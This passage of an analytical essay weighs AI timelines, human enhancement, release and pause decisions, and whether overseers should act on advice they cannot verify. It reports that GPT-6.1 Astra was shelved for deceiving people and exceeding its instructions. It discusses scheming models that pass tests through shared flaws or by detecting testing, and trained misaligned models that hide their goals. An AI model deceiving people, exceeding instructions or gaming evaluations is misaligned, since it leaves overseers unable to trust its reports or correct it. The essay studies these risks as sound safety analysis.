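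Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He expects superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. He and his colleagues state in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects governments to pause or slow AI could accept all of their reasoning and still expect later dates.

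For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events, about a broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that had automated AI research but was still a mediocre lawyer would not count. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

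The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047. Since these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

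The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. He defines AGI more demandingly than the institute does, as a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He argues that AI models got most of their abilities by imitating human work, that they still need far more examples than people do, and that the most important research was never short of programmers. Kokotajlo replies to such arguments that people have predicted obstacles to AI for years and have almost always been wrong. He adds that needing a lot of data matters less in AI research, where companies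 can generate plenty. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also mentions early results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results count against the idea that AI speeds up only the programming.

Forecasters also change their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), every forecaster in its sample who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while only one had done so in the previous year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A change of a year or two hardly matters for a method that takes 20 years, but it could determine whether a method for enhancing adults is ready in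 time.

Benson-Tilsen uses a simple model that makes it easy to compare the timelines for AGI and enhanced researchers. If AGI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the chance that it has not arrived after T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. The table uses T = 20 and T = 30 for enhanced researchers from a well-funded genetic programme, and T = 45 for the middle of Millidge's range.

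| Yearly chance of AGI | Still absent after 20 years | After 30 years | After 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A yearly chance of 2% roughly reproduces the expert panel's dates. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues gives a 60% chance of the engineer-replacing AI by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These figures are close to the bottom row, although they are for an earlier milestone. A well-funded genetic programme would probably produce its first researchers in time if the panel is right, but almost certainly would not if the AI Futures Project is right.

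### Short timelines without a pause

If Irving or Kokotajlo is right and nobody stops the race, a child conceived today will be a toddler when AI research no longer needs people. Benson-Tilsen himself calls genetic methods almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years. Overseers would still have to decide whether to release models and which research to fund, but no enhanced researchers would exist to advise them, so a verification-only rule would not change their decisions.

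Short timelines may make unverified advice more attractive, but they also make it unlikely that enhanced researchers would exist in time to give it. This greatly weakens the argument from urgency, because someone who is sure that AI is three years away has no practical reason to object to a rule against taking such advice.

Enhancement could still be worth funding. Benson-Tilsen calculates that if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, reaching a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces the total risk by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, the reduction is about one point. But this benefit comes entirely from futures in which AGI takes more than 40 years to arrive, and in most of those, overseers have time to check strategic advice.

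### A few recently enhanced adults

A fast method of enhancing adults would change this. If a treatment started to work in 2031, two years before AI overtook human experts, and twenty alignment researchers volunteered, overseers would have enhanced advisers but very little time. Refusing advice that can't be verified could do the most harm in that situation.

Adult volunteers would have decades of conduct behind them, so overseers could choose people with a record of honesty. However, that record would describe the person before the treatment. Benson-Tilsen expects that someone might need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that a treatment makes possible, so a newly enhanced adviser might be only slightly better than before. If the adviser's accuracy is 65% against the overseers' 60%, and a divergent adviser would do extra harm equal to three wrong decisions, the break-even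 probability of divergence is 0.05 / 3.35, or about 1.5%, and few overseers could be confident that anyone's probability of divergence was below that.

Two years is also too short to find out how good the advice is. Suppose ten of the advisers' recommendations have had clear results and eight were right. Advisers no better than the overseers would do at least that well 17% of the time. Ten clear results is a generous assumption, since most strategic advice takes longer than two years to prove right or wrong.

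With so few advisers, there might also be none with the judgment that overseers need. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom and philosophical insight are probably harder to raise than intelligence, but that a large enhanced population would contain some people who had both by luck. If one enhanced person in twenty had the necessary judgment, a group of twenty would have a 36% chance of containing nobody who did. Listening to such a group might still help the overseers, but they would have little evidence that they should obey it.

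### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want AI to stop first

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is not "a plan that can run alongside AI development." They expect that companies in an arms race would build superintelligence before enhanced people had solved alignment, even if today's AI led to medical advances that made those people much smarter than Einstein.

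Their claim is convincing if timelines are short, but less so on the panel's timelines. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a genetic programme that starts now and takes 30 years to produce researchers has a 55% chance of doing so before AGI arrives. If those researchers then need 15 years to do their work, the chance that they finish in time falls to 40%. These odds don't make the plan impossible, but they are poor for a problem on which Yudkowsky and Soares think human survival depends.

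The claim is also compatible with starting biological research before AI development stops. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs a purpose, and compares a pause without one to bailing out a boat without mending the hull. If enhancement is the only long-term solution, he says, producing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that smarter people could help by writing better treaties, or by advancing medicine and technology fast enough to weaken the case for racing to superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point but presumes the effect on motives would not be very large, since many people build AI for money or status.

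### A long pause and a fragile one

A pause of several decades, however governments arrived at it, would produce many enhanced researchers. Millidge roughly estimates the cost at $100,000 per child, so $1 billion would pay for 10,000. Some might choose to build AI rather than make it safe. But overseers could watch them grow up, and would have checked years of their work before asking for their opinions.

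In those conditions the rule does little harm on most questions, because overseers can wait for evidence. They can let a research programme that looks doubtful run for another five years, for example. When to end the pause remains a hard decision. Enhanced researchers might prove theorems about a new kind of AI and run experiments on small versions of it, and overseers could check all of that. But deciding whether the results are enough to justify building a superintelligence takes strategic judgment, and there would be no real test of that judgment until the superintelligence was built.

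If the pause is secure, refusing a recommendation to end it means another year without the benefits of advanced AI, but the overseers can reconsider the following year. They might be unable to reverse a decision to end it too early, so the option value of waiting favours the rule in this case.

Governments may not be able to pause AI progress until enhanced researchers exist. Benson-Tilsen hopes that governments can ban the large training runs that drive current progress, but doubts they can ban exploratory theoretical research. Irving thinks progress would continue during a slowdown, and worries that superintelligence would still arrive before long. The table's arithmetic also applies to a pause. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 10% chance of lasting 45.

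If a pause collapsed, it could leave less time than there was before it began. Kokotajlo warns that if countries keep building data centres during an agreement and then abandon it, the race could restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about four years, far less time than it takes to raise a child. Under Kokotajlo's own proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would destroy the data centres built since their agreement if the agreement broke down. He and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

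Plan A delays superintelligence to 2040 and relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research in the meantime. A genetically enhanced child born in 2028 would be 12 by then, so only a method that works on adults would produce enhanced researchers in time. Genetic enhancement could matter only if the pause lasted much longer, and Plan A does allow it to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

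If a longer pause failed after 25 years, overseers would face the same pressure as in a race today, except that thousands of enhanced researchers could by then advise them. For example, a major country might announce that it will restart training in two months, and the others would have to decide whether to follow, threaten or negotiate. The overseers would not have time to check the researchers' advice, and refusing it could do great harm. They would at least know these advisers far better than they could know twenty newly treated volunteers.

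## Decisions to release a new AI model

AI companies already have to decide whether to release models before they have all the evidence, though without enhanced researchers to advise them. Their recent decisions give some idea of how often checkable evidence arrives in time, and of what overseers do when it doesn't.

### Ruling out automated research in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The worry is that a model with this ability could greatly speed up AI development. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model above this threshold needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that misaligned goals would not lead it to do serious harm.

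Anthropic had automated tests of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Failing them shows that a model isn't ready, but passing them proves much less, because the model may only be good at short, well-defined tasks. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests, according to the technical document Anthropic published with it. In a test of making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. It scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, and Anthropic could have ruled out this ability if the score had been below 0.60. The model fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence.

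The judgment therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and supporting software would probably let it replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with such a high opinion of the model, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported a final result of 0 out of 16.

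Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold weaker than for any earlier model, and it expected models in the near future to cross it. It also wrote the argument about misaligned goals that the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* came out on 10 February, after the model was in use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thought that the company was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not get the next major model right.

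### What METR could check, and when

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines a later document, in which Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities the company didn't expect.

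The follow-up could itself introduce bias, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied a high risk. Anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to correct their answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one unclear.

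METR also objected more broadly that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have ruled that out.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own measurements of Opus 4.6's abilities and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

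METR began the review on 6 March, about a month after the model's release. It sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements after 19 days, finished the review after 52 days, on 27 April, and published it on 8 May. The evidence lag, from release to completed review, was therefore nearly three months. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review does not apply. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it requested no redactions.

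A faster review would not have removed the whole lag, because some of the evidence came from releasing the model. Suppose, for illustration, that overseers initially see a 10% chance that a model can automate a field of research. If it can, there is a 10% chance that somebody will credibly report this within a week of its release and an 80% chance within three months. Without such a report, the overseers' estimate would fall to about 9% after a week and about 2% after three months. Keeping the model unreleased for three months would provide none of this evidence, although a trial with a few outside users might provide some.

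If Anthropic had consistently refused advice that could not be verified, it would have excluded the staff survey, since nobody could check whether the answers were right. It would then have had to treat Opus 4.6 as if the model had crossed the threshold. That would have added little burden, because the company already met the security requirement and was writing the extra argument anyway. For the same reason, even a correct opinion from an enhanced researcher would hardly have changed what Anthropic did. Refusing the advice would have had far worse consequences if crossing the threshold had meant keeping the model off the market.

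### Tests that stopped a release

By contrast, OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, deceived people more than earlier models did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

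In this case the results arrived before the planned release, and OpenAI acted on them on 28 September. Waiting also seems to have set the company back only modestly. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next version, seven weeks later, on 17 November.

Tests can justify holding a model back more easily than they can justify releasing it. To hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, OpenAI needed only to find enough bad behaviour, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the tests to check. To show that a model is safe, a company has to argue that it would have found any serious problem that existed. Holding a model back still involves some judgment, because someone has to decide what standard the model must meet. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI said the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"]().

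Tests could also quickly settle whether an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, because a model that breaks into a test system has demonstrated the ability. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out such capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and expanded its testing. It released the model 27 days later. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had concluded that the model met its critical threshold, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. It was harder to determine whether the added protections were good enough for release, since a safeguard that has held so far may still fail against an attack nobody has tried.

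These cases suggest that evidence of dangerous abilities or bad behaviour tends to arrive in time, while evidence that a model lacks them takes longer. But successful tests get more publicity. When a test misses a fault, nobody may find out until much later, so one shelved model is weak evidence of how often tests miss a bad one.

Governments may get less time than companies do. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice. Thirty days would have been just enough for the extra testing of GPT-6 Astra. In that time, METR could have drawn up its first list of objections to the Opus 4.6 survey but not finished its review.

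A window before public release comes too late for some risks, because a model can sabotage or automate AI research while only its developer is using it. Anthropic, for example, used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Companies can lengthen the window before internal deployment or public release by waiting, but they may fall behind competitors. In the month it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not be making such decisions alone.

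### Why sound results can still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that more time and better tests would not remove the need for judgment, because results that are each accurate can still share a hidden weakness. For example, researchers borrow one another's methods and assumptions and share some biases. When AI agents do the research, copies of one model may all make the same mistake. AI agents can also produce far more studies than people can, which makes the links between studies harder to trace. Because each generation of AI helps to assess the next, an error in one assessment can carry over into later ones.

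The earlier example of ten papers on scheming compared full independence with complete dependence. Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose again that overseers start out thinking a model is equally likely to be honest or scheming, and that an honest model passes every test while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. This time there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw, such as a clue that the model is being tested, which would let a scheming model pass them all.

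If a model passes ten tests, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 4.8%. Another ninety passes would lower it only to about 4.76%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possible flaw, which more tests of the same kind can't detect. Overseers who thought the chance of a flaw was 1% would estimate a 1.1% probability of scheming, while those who thought the chance was 20% would estimate 17%. They could therefore disagree about releasing the model even if they accepted the same test results.

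Anthropic's sabotage report gives three reasons to think that Opus 4.6 has no consistent, dangerous goals of its own: earlier models with similar training showed no sign of such goals despite wide use, an assessment of Opus 4.6 found none, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. Anthropic considers none of these reasons sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of such goals is very low. However, the assessment would lose much of its value if Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, and the record of earlier models would be weaker evidence if they could hide theirs.

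Anthropic therefore separately tests whether a model can conceal its goals. It has also deliberately trained misaligned models, and reports that it took intensive extra training to stop one of them from readily confessing its objective. This evidence is useful, but the models were less capable than Opus 4.6, and the researchers had trained the faults into them. How far the evidence applies to a fault that arises by accident in a stronger model is again a matter of judgment.

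Time pressure can add further errors that affect many test results at once. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company doubted that this posed a significant risk, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model. But a flaw in that software could also affect the results that Anthropic relied on to reach this conclusion.

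An enhanced researcher could be especially valuable here, because noticing that a hundred reassuring results depend on one doubtful assumption takes good judgment rather than more data. Sometimes the researcher could name the assumption and suggest a test, and overseers could act on the result without having to trust the researcher. But if the advice is only that the chance that the results share a flaw is closer to 20% than to 1%, overseers can't verify it by waiting for more results of the same kind.

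### Bostrom's model of launching or waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled a much more dangerous release, the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

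(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the medical benefits. If superintelligence would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Overseers can also launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. The price of waiting is that about 2.5% of people die each year who might have benefited. If P is the current risk and s the fraction by which it falls each year, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

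sP > 0.025(1 − P).

The left side is the yearly gain in the chance of a successful launch. The right side is the yearly loss from deaths before the launch, which counts only if the launch would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan in this simple version is to wait almost nine years and launch when the risk is 32%.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before the system exists, researchers work on weaker models and theory, and progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that, as the easier problems run out. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months to a few years after the system is ready.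 In many of them, it is also best to have the system ready sooner than planned, because safety work becomes most productive at that point. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Finally, he adds tests. When the system first becomes available, overseers consider seven levels of risk equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment, so one with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails one test in five.

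The seven risk levels average 50%. Leaving aside any further safety work, one pass lowers the overseers' estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to 80%. So even a crude test can separate very dangerous systems from the rest, though it is much worse at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so ten passes in a row favour the safer system by only about 3 to 1.

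Overseers in this model do best by letting test results determine the launch date instead of setting it in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. Launch typically comes within a year or two, or later if the system was very risky at the start. The tests bring the launch forward in some scenarios and reduce the risk at launch in others. The improvement is small as a percentage of expected value. Bostrom attributes this largely to his assumptions that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

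Like Fisher's landowner, the overseers gain from waiting because what they learn can change their choice. They also give up little by waiting. At a 20% risk, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. In Bostrom's model, overseers would therefore lose little by following a verification-only rule, as long as they control the launch and have informative tests to wait for.

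Shared flaws would make the tests less informative. In Bostrom's model, each result depends only on the system's true risk, so repeated passes steadily lower the estimated risk. The table compares this with a case with a 20% chance that the tests are flawed and any system would pass them. It again leaves out further safety work.

| Passes in a row | Estimated risk if the tests are sound | Estimated risk with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
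|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 4% | 28% |

If the tests may be flawed, the estimate stops falling after a few passes and then rises slightly, because a long run of passes makes it more likely that the tests can't catch anything. Overseers who waited for all ten results would still need to judge whether the tests worked.

### Which people the model counts

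Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He leaves an analysis that includes all possible future people for later work, and also sets aside more speculative matters such as the moral status of digital minds. The main objection is that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. In his simplest model, a 30% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 30% of people. But if 30% died, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

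Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the best delay. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay rises from almost nine years to about 25 if overseers value humanity's long-term survival as much as everything that people now alive would gain from a successful launch today. The risk at launch then falls from 32% to 14%. These figures assume that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Many people who worry about extinction would value the future far more than that. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

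People now alive would also disagree with one another. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people, so overseers could not choose a date that was best for everyone even if they agreed about the risk.

The same disagreement could arise between overseers and an enhanced researcher without any dishonesty or wish for power. A researcher who cared only about people now alive would advise launching at a 32% risk, while overseers who gave the future equal weight would want to wait until the risk fell to 14%. The overseers might not realise that the researcher's values differed from theirs, because a researcher who shared their values but thought the system was safer than they did would give the same advice.

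## Decisions to pause AI development

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without asking anyone else. A company can also decide alone to stop developing more capable models, but if its competitors carry on, one of them may well build a dangerous model instead. To delay the danger, several companies and at least two governments would probably have to agree to a pause and to some way of checking that the others are complying, which takes a long time to arrange.

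Governments therefore have to start preparing well before they need the pause. Suppose that dangerous AI is four years away, that convincing evidence of the danger will appear one year beforehand, and that it takes two years to negotiate a pause and build the means to enforce it. Governments that wait for the evidence will be ready a year too late. Waiting works only if the time between the evidence and the danger is longer than the time needed to prepare. Overseers deciding whether to release a model can test it first, but governments may have to decide on a pause before anyone has built the model that would provide the evidence.

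A pause that comes too early delays the benefits of AI and uses up political support, which may be hard to win again if the predicted danger doesn't appear. Researchers may also learn less from today's AI systems than from later ones, which is why in Bostrom's model it is often better to build the system first and then pause.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts guided their report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They explain that AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may leave policymakers stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition, which *The California Report on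 Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, added that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. That possibility matters especially for a pause, because if the danger grew gradually, governments would probably have some smaller accidents to learn from.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to testing. Tests run before a model's release often fail to predict how it behaves in real use, and models have become better at telling when someone is testing them. Companies also know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they may have more capable models that only their staff can use. Meanwhile, major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

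Rules written in advance can also go out of date. Some governments require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them use more computing power when they answer, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than lawmakers expected. A pause triggered by the same threshold would have the same problem.

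The dilemma gives no reason to prefer either acting or waiting, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. Policymakers can check how long past laws took to pass and how well past tests predicted accidents, but they need strategic judgment to decide whether it would be worse to act too early or too late.

### If-then commitments

One possible way out of the dilemma is to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a pause. In an if-then commitment, an AI developer states that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay development or release until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, argued in *We're Not Ready* that far more people might support a conditional pause than an immediate one. People who think the danger is remote can accept the condition because they don't expect any model to meet it soon.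 Karnofsky disclosed in the same post that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Commitments to pause development if tests show that a chosen condition has been met would suit overseers who refuse strategic advice they cannot verify. The overseers would need strategic judgment only to choose the condition, while there was still time to argue about it, and could then rely on test results.

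Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, included stronger defences against misuse and theft, for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what protections much more capable models would need. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

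Williams and Freund note that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to cases in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. METR's original proposal had been stricter about honesty, expecting a company that used such an exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

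When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also planned to use the evidence to urge governments and competitors to act as well (Anthropic, 2026). It expected to need their help because one company probably could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

### Thresholds without clear answers

In May 2025 Anthropic began using ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest models was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap a "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

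Suppose Anthropic must be 95% sure that a model is harmless before it calls the risk low, and governments must be 80% sure that it is dangerous before they agree to a pause. If the estimated chance of danger is 40%, Anthropic will add protections but won't be able to persuade governments to pause. The estimate could rise from 5% to 80% before governments acted.

Biological weapons were the clearest example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But a model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be little help to an untrained person in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but reported that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

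The company's announcement does not name the trial, but one that the research group Active Site published in the same month shows how this can happen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those involved in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

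So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. Both a sceptic citing the overall result and a worried official citing the cell cultures would be describing the trial accurately.

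In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the researchers who ran the trial describes its delays. Setting up and running the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. The results were still useful, because most experts had expected AI to help more, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. But the results came about eight months after the trial began, and they were about the models of mid-2025.

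Future trials could be faster, since much of the work went into designing the tasks and recruiting people, and adding another model is fairly easy. The researcher proposes running them perhaps twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. If a trial found a problem, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. The researcher acknowledges that this works only if release decisions are reasonably reversible. It would therefore do little against irreversible harm, which is the main reason for wanting a pause.

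### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but moved more demanding measures, such as security against the strongest state-backed hackers, to the industry recommendations. It also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptably low.

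In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also removed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, which Opus 4.6 had come close to crossing that month. The new threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

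Anthropic's reasons for the change included ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that it could not meet alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic puts most weight on competition. It argues that if one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

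Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the old policy distorted the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were below the thresholds.

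Any rule that makes a pause depend on evidence puts pressure on the people who gather that evidence, because they know what they would lose if it led to a pause. This pressure could matter in a staff survey like the one on Opus 4.6, where Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk. A company afraid of having to pause would have a strong motive to do the same.

Williams and Freund consider what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the commitment and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exit, which would have encouraged it to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. They think dropping the commitment openly was better, although they first reacted negatively to the change. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

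They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a more credible warning than a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open, and point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

### Competition or missing evidence?

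Many critics think competition explains the change in Anthropic's policy better than missing evidence does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, on the grounds that competition made such a principle unhelpful.

In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Critics argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, and that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another commenter objected that the company treated political support for a pause as something it could only observe, although its leaders could help create that support by publicly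 saying a pause was possible and desirable. Others pointed to the money that Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's household stood to make when the company went public.

Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He said he had always expected the policies to work mainly by encouraging regulation, and had written about exits from the start. But his reply does not address the complaint that Anthropic's staff had given people a different impression, and he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

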